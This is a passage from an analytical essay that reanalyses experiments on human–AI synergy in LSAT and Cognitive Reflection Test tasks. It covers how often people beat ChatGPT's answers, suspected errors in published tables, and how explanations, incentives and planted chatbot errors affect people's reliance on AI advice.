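Stronger participants might have done better. The undergraduates in Kruger and Dunning's original study averaged 12.9 without help, according to Jansen and colleagues, which is almost exactly what the first experiment's participants scored with ChatGPT. Students like these would have been nearly as accurate as GPT-4o, and the earlier experiment with RoBERTa found synergy when people and the AI were about equally accurate. By contrast, people like Fernandes and colleagues' participants got just under half the problems right without help, while ChatGPT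 got 68 percent.

### Did more than half of the users beat ChatGPT?

The averages show no synergy, but Fernandes and colleagues see signs of it in individual results. In the first experiment, 136 users (55 percent) scored higher than ChatGPT. In the second, 145 of 245 users (59 percent) did, compared with 30 of 207 people (14 percent) in the unaided group.

But a score of 14 is enough to beat ChatGPT's average, and some of ChatGPT's own runs must have scored that high too. To judge whether 55 percent is impressive, we need to know how often a single ChatGPT run beats that average.

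The scores in the first experiment were tightly bunched. The researchers sorted users into four groups by score, which would normally hold a quarter of the people each. So many people had the same score that the groups came out very uneven:

- 110 people scored 13 or less, with an average of 10.82.
- 59 people scored exactly 14.
- 55 people scored exactly 15.
- 22 people scored exactly 16.

The last three groups make up the 136 winners, so 59 of them won by the smallest possible margin, and nobody scored above 16.

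The preprint gives the average score of ChatGPT's 100 runs but not the individual scores. The table therefore compares the users' scores with how ChatGPT's could have been distributed under two simple assumptions. The first is that ChatGPT has the same 68 percent chance of getting each question right. The second is that it always misses the same four questions and has an 85 percent chance on each of the other sixteen. Both give an average of 13.65.

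| Score | Users in the first experiment | ChatGPT alone, same chance on all 20 questions | ChatGPT alone, always misses four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or more | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 16 | 9% | 11% | 8% |
| 15 | 22% | 16% | 22% |
| 14 | 24% | 19% | 28% |
| 13 or less | 45% | 46% | 42% |
| *Above ChatGPT's average* | *55%* | *54%* | *58%* |

Under either assumption, more than half of ChatGPT's own runs would beat its average. A group of people who copied every answer without reading the questions could therefore produce the same 55 percent. The figure is not evidence that any individual did better than the chatbot, though it doesn't rule this out. It doesn't distinguish a person who corrected two of the chatbot's errors and changed one correct answer to a wrong one from a person who copied a lucky set of replies.

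The last column fits the users' scores well, except the lowest. Among users who scored 14 or more, the average was 14.7, the same as for the simulated runs. Among those who scored 13 or less, it was 10.8, compared with 12.3 for the simulated runs. This shortfall among the low scorers accounts for nearly all of the gap between the users and ChatGPT. If the assumption is roughly right, more than half of the users did about as well as a good run of ChatGPT, while a minority did much worse than even a bad run. The low scorers may have overruled ChatGPT too often or not paid attention.

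A fair count of the people who outperform ChatGPT alone would need a different design, such as having each person take several tests with the chatbot, so that one lucky score wouldn't determine the result. With a single test, synergy should at least produce more people with top scores that ChatGPT alone seldom or never reaches.

### Why nobody scored above 16

If each question had been equally hard for ChatGPT, about 20 of the 246 users could have scored 17 or more just by copying its answers, but none did. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT got about four of the questions wrong nearly every time and that hardly any users corrected more than one or two of these.

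At least a few people can probably score higher than 16 without help. If the scores of Jansen and colleagues' participants followed a bell curve, about 90 of the 3,543 would have scored 17 or more. The same proportion of the ChatGPT users would be six people. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but this estimate suggests that a few able people may have lost points by using ChatGPT. On some of the questions ChatGPT always missed, they may have abandoned a correct answer after reading ChatGPT's, or not worked out their own because one was already on the screen.

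Some of the official answers may also be disputable. *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions*, from the Law School Admission Council, which produces the LSAT, warns candidates that several choices could conceivably answer a question and tells them to pick the best. Jansen and colleagues gave their participants a similar instruction. When two answers are defensible, a careful reader can choose one of them and still lose the point.

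Small changes of wording can make this worse. One of the problems is about lie detectors, and the preprint has "aware" where a companion question on the same passage evidently has "unaware". In a thread started by charanrana on GMAT Club, a forum for people preparing for business school exams, a test-preparation company explains the argument. Lie detectors pick up bodily changes, such as stress, that usually come with *knowingly* telling a lie. A speaker who is unaware that a statement is false may show no such changes and so go undetected. With "aware", the sentence would be about people who know they are lying, whom a lie detector should be able to catch.

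The official answer may not have followed from the passage if the participants and ChatGPT saw the version with "aware", but if the slip is only in the preprint, it didn't affect the scores. Even the companion question has puzzled readers. Its official answer is that the threat of a lie detector test has led many criminals to confess, and one forum member asked how the threat could affect people who don't know they are lying.

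Suppose the answer key is wrong on one question and ChatGPT picks the better answer. ChatGPT loses a point, and so does every user who agrees with it. A user who overrules it in favor of the worse answer gains a point and appears to have corrected an error. Since most users followed ChatGPT most of the time, the bad question would lower both averages by a similar amount and barely change the gap between them. But it would also mean that one of ChatGPT's six apparent errors wasn't an error, so people had fewer real chances to improve on its answers.

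### What users did with the chatbot

After the test, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants to describe how they had used the chatbot and sorted their replies into four groups. The largest, with 145 people (59 percent), relied heavily on ChatGPT, typically pasting in the question and taking the answer without examining it. Another 31 (13 percent) described it as a partner, in phrases like "we did this", and 53 (22 percent) worked out their own answer and used ChatGPT to check it. The remaining 17 (7 percent) gave an unclear description or didn't find it useful.

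The people who checked their own answers come closest to what synergy requires, because they had an independent opinion to compare with ChatGPT's. In the preprint's table, they have the lowest average score, 10.5, compared with about 13 for the two groups that relied more on ChatGPT and 13.3 for the people with unclear descriptions. Taken at face value, this would mean that thinking for yourself first is the worst way to use a chatbot.

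The scores in the table's last two rows are almost certainly swapped. Each score is a whole number, so a group's total must be too. A total of 705 correct answers gives 53 people an average of 13.302, but no whole-number total gives 17 people that average. An average of 10.5 is impossible for either 53 or 17 people because the total would include half a correct answer. It is possible for 16 people, and the preprint's text puts the last group at 6.5 percent of participants, which is 16 people.

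Other figures also suggest that the scores were swapped. As printed, the four groups' averages combine to 12.5, well below the overall average of 12.98. With the scores swapped back, they combine to 12.9. Fernandes and colleagues also write that the way people used ChatGPT made no visible difference to their performance, which would be hard to reconcile with a gap of two and a half questions.

With this correction, the people who checked their own answers averaged 13.3, which is the highest of the four groups by only about a quarter of a question and still slightly below ChatGPT's 13.65. With only 53 people, the uncertainty is about 0.4 points, so their true average could easily be level with ChatGPT's or a little higher. People also chose their own strategy. Those who chose to work out their own answers may be better at logic to begin with, and their descriptions may not match what they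 did on all twenty questions.

The chat logs from the first experiment contain 11,944 prompts from 246 participants, or about 49 per person and 2.4 per question. This seems at first to conflict with the researchers' account, in a press statement about the study, that most people prompted ChatGPT only once per question.

Most people could have sent only one prompt per question even though the average was 2.4, because a few heavy users can raise an average a lot. For example, the average would be about 2.4 if 60 percent of people sent exactly one prompt per question and the others sent between four and five.

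Most of the prompts were also not real follow-ups. The researchers compared each prompt with the text of the questions using cosine similarity, a score for how closely the wording of two texts matches. They removed any prompt that scored above 60 percent because it was probably a copy of the question, with or without the answer choices. This left 3,074 prompts, such as requests for clarification and questions about a particular answer choice or how sure ChatGPT was. That averages about one for every 1.6 questions, but the prompts probably came mostly from a smaller group of participants.

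The filter removed 8,870 prompts, or 1.8 per question, so people must have pasted in many questions more than once. They may have pasted the passage and the answer choices separately, or asked the same question again to see whether the answer changed. The filter may also have removed some real follow-ups, because a prompt containing the whole question plus "I think it's D, is that wrong?" would still look very similar to the question. The count of 3,074 therefore probably understates how much people discussed the problems, although most clearly didn't discuss them much.

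### Why users missed ChatGPT's errors

People overrule an adviser when they think it might be wrong, and these users thought ChatGPT was rarely wrong. After the first experiment, they estimated on average that it would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems by itself. Some of them must have entered numbers above 20, because the estimates vary more than they could if everyone had stayed within the limit, and this will have raised the average a little. But the averages were similar in groups whose estimates varied less, at 17.7 among people who scored 14 and 18.0 among people who scored 16. Participants had guessed 16.5 before starting, so an hour of working with ChatGPT seems to have raised their opinion of it.

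Someone who expects 18 correct answers out of 20 will look for two errors, when there were about six. The users also thought they would have got 11.6 right without ChatGPT, so they had little reason to trust their own judgment when they disagreed with it. They were right to trust ChatGPT more, since people without it scored below 10, but they wrongly thought that following it would get them nearly full marks.

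Users' estimates of their own scores were just as high. In the first experiment, they thought they had got 16.5 questions right when they had got 13. In the second, they estimated 17.1 when they had got 13.3, despite the offer of a bonus for accuracy. They seem to have assumed they had done about as well as ChatGPT, which was nearly true, and overestimated both scores by about four questions.

The second experiment doesn't support the conclusion that ChatGPT made people overconfident. Its unaided participants thought they had got 13.6 questions right when they had got 9.7, so they too overestimated by about four. The impression that AI causes overconfidence comes mainly from comparing the first experiment's participants with Jansen and colleagues' participants, who overestimated by only 1.4 questions but were recruited from a different site several years earlier.

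People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly scored no better than others, and they overestimated their scores by slightly more. The correlation between self-rated understanding and overestimation was about 0.2 in both experiments.

The study received attention mainly for its finding about the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with low scores to overestimate themselves much more than people with high scores. Jansen and colleagues had found evidence that low scorers on these problems are worse at telling whether an answer is right. Using a statistical model, Fernandes and colleagues found this pattern among unaided people in both experiments, but not among ChatGPT users. Low scorers who used ChatGPT still overestimated themselves by more, but in the model, overconfidence shared by all users could account for this. Fernandes and colleagues caution that ChatGPT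 may have made people similarly skilled while leaving them unaware of how well they were doing. The finding has little bearing on synergy, which depends on whether people can spot *particular* wrong answers.

Users were very confident in their wrong answers, though slightly less than in their right ones. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77 out of 100 when their answer was wrong and 82 when it was right. In the second, it was 83 and 86.

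Fernandes and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer of theirs than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Someone whose confidence is unrelated to being right has an AUC of 0.5, and someone who is always more confident in right answers has an AUC of 1. ChatGPT users averaged 0.62 in both experiments, and 36 of the 246 people in the first did no better than chance. The unaided group averaged 0.61, so people had about as much trouble judging their answers with ChatGPT as without it.

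Confidence ratings with an AUC of 0.62 aren't much use for deciding when to overrule a chatbot. Suppose a user copies all twenty answers, 13 right and 7 wrong, and then reconsiders the five they trust least. If their confidence ratings follow bell curves, about 2.4 of those five will be wrong, compared with 1.75 if they had picked five at random. The other 2.6 will be right. If the user changes all five and finds the correct replacement for half of the wrong ones, they gain about 1.2 points and lose about 2.6.

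They could avoid most of that loss by treating doubt only as a reason to recheck an answer, and changing it only if they find a specific flaw in ChatGPT's argument. But that means working through the problem themselves, which most of these users apparently didn't do.

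## A 2026 LSAT experiment in which people beat their AI adviser

The people who worked with GPT-4o could ask it to explain anything, but most pasted in the question and took the answer. We therefore can't learn much from their scores about how reading an explanation affects people. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Ruth Cohen, Lu Feng, Ayala Bloch and Sarit Kraus fixed the chatbot's answers in advance and varied only what people saw alongside those answers.

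They recruited 80 science and engineering students through university mailing lists and paid them 10 shekels for each correct answer, with a minimum of 20. Each student answered ten LSAT questions, cut down to four answers each, with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5 that was right on six of them. The students couldn't chat with it. They read a fixed text, which differed between four groups of 20:

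- *Prediction only*: the recommended answer.
- *Probabilities*: the recommended answer and the probability ChatGPT-5 gave for each of the four choices.
- *Expert explanation*: the recommended answer and an explanation that Bansal and colleagues had prepared for their 2021 experiment.
- *ChatGPT's explanation*: the recommended answer and ChatGPT-5's own written explanation.

### Where the best group gained its points

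Each group gave 120 answers to questions that ChatGPT-5 had got right and 80 to questions it had got wrong, so the paper's percentages convert to whole numbers of answers.

| What people saw | Correct answers kept, out of 120 | Retention rate | Errors corrected, out of 80 | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 75 | 62.5% | 22 | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 66 | 55.0% | 28 | 35.0% | 47.0% |
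| Expert explanation | 82 | 68.3% | 29 | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 107 | 89.2% | 38 | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The retention and recovery rates reproduce all four scores. With the AI at 60 percent, the identity *T* = *a*·*g* + (1 − *a*)·*r* gives

- prediction only: 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 0.485
- probabilities: 0.6 × 0.550 + 0.4 × 0.350 = 0.470
- expert explanation: 0.6 × 0.683 + 0.4 × 0.362 = 0.555
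- ChatGPT's explanation: 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725

Three of the groups would have scored higher by copying every recommendation. The students who saw only the recommended answer corrected 22 wrong recommendations but rejected 45 correct ones. Those who read ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected 38 and rejected 13, so their accuracy was 12.5 percentage points higher than that of the advice.

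Compared with the prediction-only group, they got 48 more answers right, 32 from following good advice more often and 16 from rejecting bad advice more often. ChatGPT-5's explanations thus raised both retention and recovery. The rise in recovery is unusual. In the 2021 experiment, explanations raised retention but lowered recovery, and Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found the same with language models. In their study, explanations made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike, and only a format they call "dual" explanations helped people tell the two apart.

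### How an explanation could give an error away

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people outperform an AI only if it lets them check the answer more easily than they could work it out themselves. Its clearest example is a maze. Finding a way through may take a long search, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, if an AI judges whether a hotel review is fake and lists the words that most influenced its verdict, the reader can see how it reached the verdict but not whether the verdict is right.

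They put the explanations from the 2021 LSAT experiment among those that don't allow checking. But they also describe checkability as a matter of degree, and an LSAT explanation is at least partly checkable. Everything it refers to is in a passage a few sentences long, so a reader can compare each claim with the text.

Cohen and colleagues' prompt may have made this easier. They asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four choices, describing what the choice says and how it relates to the argument, along with its confidence that the choice is correct. They showed the explanations to the students unedited. If the students saw all four, they had a description of the right answer even when ChatGPT-5 recommended a wrong one.

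For the library question in the first section, suppose the chatbot recommends (D), that borrowers with large fines used to stay away. Its note on (B) might still read, "Text reminders began in the same month, so they could have caused some of the increase." A student who had overlooked the reminders would then only have to notice that (B), the right answer, weakens the argument more than (D) does, which is much easier than finding the flaw unaided. The student would get less help from the letter (D) alone, which gives them nothing to check, or from an argument only for (D), which draws attention away from (B).

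Another difference is that Bansal and colleagues wrote the expert arguments for wrong answers themselves, and a person who knows an answer is wrong can avoid mentioning its weak point. ChatGPT-5 was explaining its own mistakes, so its explanations were more likely to include the faulty step. The experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the explanations from the effect of how many choices they covered, because the chatbot's explanations may have differed from the experts' in both ways.

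The students also preferred the chatbot's explanations, rating their clarity 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.7 for the experts'.

People can miss a chatbot's error even when its explanation plainly contradicts its answer. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals GPT-5's step-by-step analyses of 15 critical-thinking questions and asked whether each response was correct. In seven responses, the researchers had changed the final yes-or-no conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could see that it supported the opposite answer. People caught the wrong conclusion an estimated 25 percent of the time when the response was short, 54 percent when it was of medium length and 31 percent when it was long. Each length had only two or three wrong responses, so the advantage of medium length may come from the particular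 questions. But at every length, people missed about half of the errors or more, even though they knew that their job was to judge the chatbot.

### The same method with visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues also ran the comparison on RAVEN matrices, which are grids of shapes with one panel missing. The solver works out the pattern and picks the missing panel from eight choices. The AI advice was again right on six questions out of ten. The four groups that received it scored between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, while an unaided group of 20 people scored 24.6 percent.

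Explanations from a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced the pattern that researchers usually find. People kept 84.2 percent of its correct answers but corrected only 16.2 percent of its errors, the lowest recovery rate of the four groups. The identity gives a score of 57 percent, just below the accuracy of the advice alone. Someone who knew the recommendation was wrong and guessed among the other seven panels would be right 14 percent of the time, so these explanations gave people almost no help in finding the right panel. On the LSAT questions, the same kind of guess among the three remaining choices would be right 33 percent of the time, while the students were right 47.5 percent of the time when the advice was wrong.

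The best group in the visual study saw the probabilities that DCNet, a neural network built for such puzzles, gave to each of the eight panels. The group corrected 37.5 percent of DCNet's errors and got 121 of 200 answers right (60.5 percent), one more than if it had copied DCNet every time. DCNet often spread its probabilities over several panels, which could have warned people that its top answer might be wrong. In the LSAT study, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so people had little warning of its errors.

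The differences in recovery between the visual groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The groups also worked on different sets of ten puzzles, because the researchers needed six right and four wrong answers from each model. Some of the gap between the groups given Claude's explanations and DCNet's probabilities may therefore come from differences in the puzzles.

In an earlier study, 27 master's students saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterward. Seeing the answer made them more accurate, while the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, students switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time if they had the lowest confidence in their own, and 36 percent of the time if they had the highest.

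Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit the LSAT better because its questions are also verbal. To judge whether a sentence about rotating triangles is true, a reader has to check it against a picture. The researchers acknowledge that the two studies also used different models and that the explanations may have differed in quality, so they can't say which difference mattered.

A simple rule scored higher than any of the visual groups. It used DCNet's answer when DCNet's top probability was more than 10 percentage points above its second, and otherwise used the answer of the person who had seen the probabilities. The rule scored 69.5 percent when applied to the best group's answers, keeping 95 percent of DCNet's correct answers and correcting 31.2 percent of its errors. People in that group had corrected slightly more errors on their own, but the rule kept them from replacing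 correct answers with wrong ones when DCNet's top choice had a clear lead. The researchers chose the threshold before looking at the scores, but they haven't tested the rule on a new group.

### Is the LSAT result more than luck?

Each group had only 20 people, but the differences in accuracy were large. The paper reports a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 22.30 (p < 0.001). This test ranks all 80 people by accuracy and checks whether some groups rank higher than chance would explain. The group with ChatGPT-5's explanations did significantly better than each of the others.

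The paper prints the same statistic, 22.30, for the differences in accuracy and in recovery rates. Two different measures of the same people would hardly ever agree to two decimal places, so one of the figures is probably a copying error, likely the one for recovery. Scores within a group would have to vary by about 1.7 questions out of ten to produce 22.30 for accuracy, which is ordinary. For recovery, the number of errors people corrected would have to vary by only about half a question out of four, when one question would be normal. With normal variation, the statistic for recovery would be about 7, with a p-value of roughly 0.07.

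The raw counts also make the recovery result look less secure than the retention result. Readers of ChatGPT-5's explanations kept 107 correct answers and readers of the expert explanations kept 82, a gap about four times its uncertainty if we treat the answers as independent. Readers of ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected 38 errors and readers of the expert explanations corrected 29, a gap only about 1.5 times its uncertainty. The prediction-only group corrected 22 errors, and the gap between that group and the ChatGPT-5 group is 2.7 times its uncertainty. So people probably caught more errors with ChatGPT-5's explanations than with no explanation, but perhaps no more than with the experts' explanations.

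The group's lead over the advice is more certain. If scores varied by 1.7 questions, the average of 20 people would be uncertain by about 0.4 questions, much less than the lead of 1.25. With the prediction-only group's recovery rate, the group's score would have dropped to 64.5 percent, still above the advice.

These calculations don't account for the choice of questions, and all the evidence on recovery comes from four questions. If ChatGPT-5's explanation for one of them was so poor that all 20 students rejected it and found the right answer, the students would have corrected only 18 of the other 60 errors, or 30 percent.

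The LSAT study also had no unaided group, so it can't directly establish strong synergy, but strong synergy seems likely. The students who saw only the recommended answer scored 48.5 percent. Unaided students would have had to score 24 points higher than that to match the best group, and advice that is right 60 percent of the time would rarely lower scores by that much.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a similar LSAT experiment in which people did worse than their AI adviser. The researchers arranged for the language model's advice to be right half the time. People answered 36.0 percent of the questions correctly by themselves and 46.1 percent after seeing the advice, almost four points less than if they had copied it. They had little basis for correcting the advice, because when it was wrong, their own first answers had been right on only about 12 of every 50 questions.

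### Beating the advice and beating ChatGPT-5

Cohen and colleagues chose the 60 percent accuracy because they wanted advice that was useful but fallible. Before the experiment, they checked ChatGPT-5's answers to difficult questions and selected six that it got right and four that it got wrong. They didn't invent or alter any of the answers, or the explanations ChatGPT-5 gave for the four wrong ones.

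GPT-5 rarely makes such errors. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), it answered 99 percent of 633 LSAT logical reasoning questions correctly, and 95 percent with its extended reasoning turned off. But the ten questions presumably came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, as the expert explanations did, and that experiment had only twenty questions. If so, ChatGPT-5 missed at least four of the twenty. It may have answered without much reasoning, or some of the questions may have had a second defensible answer.

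If each error was a single response, ChatGPT-5 might well have got some of the four questions right on a second try. The best group averaged 7.25 out of 10. ChatGPT-5 would match that if it repeated its six correct answers and got the other four questions right 31 percent of the time. When Ku put 1,037 LSAT questions to GPT-5 five times each, its first answer was wrong on 28 of them, but the most common of its five answers was right on 18 of those 28. If the four errors here were similar, asking again would fix about half of them, and ChatGPT-5 alone would score about 8 out of 10. ChatGPT-5 may repeat these errors more often than that, but nobody can tell without fresh runs. The students who had ChatGPT-5's explanations scored higher than the advice on their screens, but that isn't yet evidence that they would outscore ChatGPT-5 itself.

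A much larger experiment has a more serious version of the same problem. For *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) chose ten LSAT questions on which GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, had each scored 5 out of 10. 559 people then answered the questions with a live chatbot. Those who saw only GPT-5's answers averaged 6.18, and those who also saw a summary of its reasoning averaged 6.11. A third group read gpt-oss-20b's full reasoning before they could reveal its answer, and averaged 5.46. All three averages are significantly above 5.

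But the chatbot generated new answers for each person. If GPT-5 repeated its five correct answers and got the other five right 24 percent of the time, people could have averaged 6.18 correct answers by copying it. The baseline of 5 came from the runs the researchers used to choose the questions, and it probably understates how many questions the chatbot got right during the experiment.

The comparison between the two GPT-5 groups doesn't depend on that baseline, and it is the best available check on whether a chatbot's reasoning helps. With nearly 190 people in each group, the summary changed scores by −0.07 questions, and the uncertainty allows for a benefit of at most about two percentage points. The summary mainly raised people's trust in the AI. Cohen and colleagues found a benefit of 24 percentage points with 20 people per group. A summary of how the model reached one answer may be less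 useful than a comment on every choice, and people who can chat may not read as closely as people given a fixed text. But the larger study makes it unlikely that a chatbot's explanations generally help people on LSAT questions as much as Cohen and colleagues found.

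## A chatbot with planted wrong answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test

Researchers can plant a chatbot's errors instead of estimating how often it would repeat its own. They decide at random, for each question, whether it gives a right or a wrong answer. The chatbot is then wrong as often on easy questions as on hard ones, so question difficulty can't explain any drop in people's scores when the advice is wrong. The LSAT experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* did this with fixed texts shown after everyone had given a first answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in a live chatbot that people were free to ignore.

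Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who gave 9,593 answers in all. They preregistered the experiments, meaning they put their hypotheses and planned analyses on record in advance.

### A trap in every question

Shane Frederick introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) in 2005. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and test-takers must find the price of the ball.

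The ball costs 5 cents. If it costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

Most people who miss a CRT question make the same mistake. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier results in which people gave the intuitive wrong answer to such questions 55 percent of the time. LSAT questions also have tempting wrong answers, such as (D) in the library question, but people go wrong on them in various ways. CRT answers are also much easier to check than LSAT answers. For example, adding up the two prices shows that 10 cents can't be right.

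*A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports that 44 percent of 2,272 people had seen the test or something like it before, and that they scored higher than the others. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded questions, and participants typed their answers instead of choosing from a list.

### Following right and wrong advice

Each question came with a chat window running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one, with a short explanation and the same confidence in both cases. Participants could use the chat as much as they liked or never open it.

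In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a university laboratory. The 121 without a chatbot answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. The 238 with a chatbot answered 71.0 percent correctly when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones.

These scores include the nearly half of questions on which people didn't consult the chatbot. When they did consult it, they followed its advice 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent if it was wrong. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall than unaided people (77 against 65 out of 100). ChatGPT users on the LSAT problems were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

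The 79.8 percent figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have given the planted answer anyway. Someone who had already thought of 10 cents before the chatbot suggested it still counts as having followed wrong advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all questions. If it only affected the 52.8 percent of cases in which people opened the chat, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points in those cases. So of every 80 people who followed wrong advice, roughly 27 would have been right without it, and the other 53 would probably have been wrong anyway.

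*To Rely or Not to Rely?* avoids this problem by counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. People given plain advice switched to the chatbot's answer 66 percent of the time when it was right and 56 percent of the time when it was wrong. These figures come from two hard LSAT questions, so many first answers were probably guesses.

### Did people beat the chatbot's answers?

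Shaw and Nave compared people who had the chatbot with people who didn't, not with the chatbot alone. We can calculate that second comparison from their figures if we know how often the chatbot was right.

The paper describes about half of the chatbot's answers as wrong, and the third experiment confirms this. Its control group scored 68.5 percent when the chatbot was right, 30.7 percent when it was wrong and 49.6 percent overall, exactly halfway between the two. If the split was also even in the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored (71.0 + 31.5)/2, or about 51 percent, compared with 50 percent for the chatbot alone. The uncertainty in people's average is about one point, so this is a tie. If the chatbot was right on 52.1 percent of questions or more, people would have scored the same as the chatbot or lower.

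Someone who always knew whether to trust the chatbot or themselves would have scored about 73 percent, much higher than participants did. This was possible because the chatbot's errors were random, so it was right on about half of the questions that people would have missed.

The tie also depends on the chatbot being optional. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they still answered correctly at most 20 percent of the time, or closer to 15 percent if their corrections succeeded as often as in the three experiments combined. When it was right, they answered correctly 92.7 percent of the time. Overall, they were right on 54 to 57 percent of the questions where they opened the chat, a few points above the chatbot's accuracy. On the other questions, they were right about 45 to 48 percent of the time, slightly less often than the chatbot would have been.

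If everyone had been shown the chatbot's advice, they might therefore have scored slightly higher than the chatbot. But people who choose not to consult a chatbot may treat its advice differently, and may also know which questions they can answer alone.

This kind of lead would disappear with a more accurate chatbot. People who keep 92.7 percent of its right answers and correct 15 to 20 percent of its wrong ones score the same as the chatbot alone when it is right about 67 to 73 percent of the time.

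### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one of the seven questions, and 228 of them had only 30 seconds per question. The third experiment had 450 people, of whom 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. In both experiments, the question without the chatbot came at a random point in the test, and the unaided scores come from that question.

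| Group | Unaided | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All questions with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | about 51% (calculated) |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | not given | not given | 51.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | not given | not given | 38.9% |
| Third, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Third, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

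People with a 30-second limit scored about 11 points below the chatbot's 50 percent, although they did better with it than without it. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, and reading the chatbot's replies took up some of the 30 seconds. Even so, those who opened the chat at least twice averaged about 42 percent, compared with 34 percent for those who opened it once or never. Without a time limit, people who opened it that often and those who didn't scored about the same, at 50 and 51.5 percent.

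Only people who got both money and feedback clearly outscored the chatbot's answers, by about 13 points. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2 percent versus 87.6 percent), so they weren't simply more suspicious of everything the chatbot wrote.

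This is synergy, but apparently not strong synergy, because the same people scored 64.2 percent without the chatbot and using it didn't raise their average. They gained about 17 points when the chatbot was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong. Much of their lead over the chatbot probably came from their own skill at the questions. Feedback may have taught them that the obvious answer was usually wrong, which would help with or without a chatbot.

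The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Money alone seems to help somewhat. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films and offered them advice from a chatbot that was nearly always wrong. In two of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These participants consulted the chatbot less often, and their accuracy rose from 10 to 17 percent in one experiment and from 11 to 16 percent in the other. People with no chatbot still did better, getting about 30 percent right.

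### Who resisted the wrong answers

Shaw and Nave gave participants a two-minute intelligence test and asked how much they trusted AI and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. Across the three experiments, they looked at cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the intelligence test had about 63 percent lower odds of following the wrong answer rather than correcting it. The odds were 54 percent lower for people one standard deviation higher in enjoyment of thinking, but more than four times as high for people one standard deviation higher in trust in AI.

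More intelligent people would do better on these questions anyway, so some of their apparent resistance to bad advice may just reflect knowing the answer. The link with trust is also hard to interpret, because participants rated their trust after the test. Relying on the chatbot and never learning that it was wrong may have led some people to rate it more highly.

### Planted errors and real ones

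The planted errors resemble those of older language models. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, found that GPT-3 gave intuitive wrong answers to CRT questions much as people do, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, a more recent system called Jev correctly answered 99 percent of 150 such questions, each with four options.

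The 50 percent baseline therefore comes from a chatbot that Shaw and Nave deliberately made worse. GPT-4o without the hidden instructions would presumably have scored much higher. Suppose it got 95 percent right, and people used it exactly as in the first experiment. They would score 0.95 × 71.0 + 0.05 × 31.5, or about 69 percent, 26 points below the chatbot. Most of that loss would come from people not consulting the chatbot. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* warns against treating its scores as realistic joint performance, for the same reason.

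It is less clear whether people would catch real errors more often than planted ones. The planted errors were hard to notice because they were the mistakes people were already inclined to make. But they were easy to check, and they weren't concentrated on the hard questions, as a good chatbot's real errors may be.

The advice in Marcoccia and colleagues' study was mostly real errors that a model called Step 3.5 Flash had made without being told to be wrong. In the groups with no money at stake, people got 27.5 percent of the questions right without the chatbot and only 9.2 percent with it. Real errors can therefore mislead people as much as planted ones, at least when people can't check the answer by reasoning, as with a question about the color of a film character's turtle.

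In that study, showing the advice automatically made little difference. Without money at stake, accuracy was 11 percent when people had to ask for the advice and 7 percent when it appeared automatically in a separate experiment. But the people who had to ask did so on more than five of the six questions, while Shaw and Nave's participants asked for it on only about half the questions, so automatic advice could have changed their scores more.

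### Surrender or reasonable trust?

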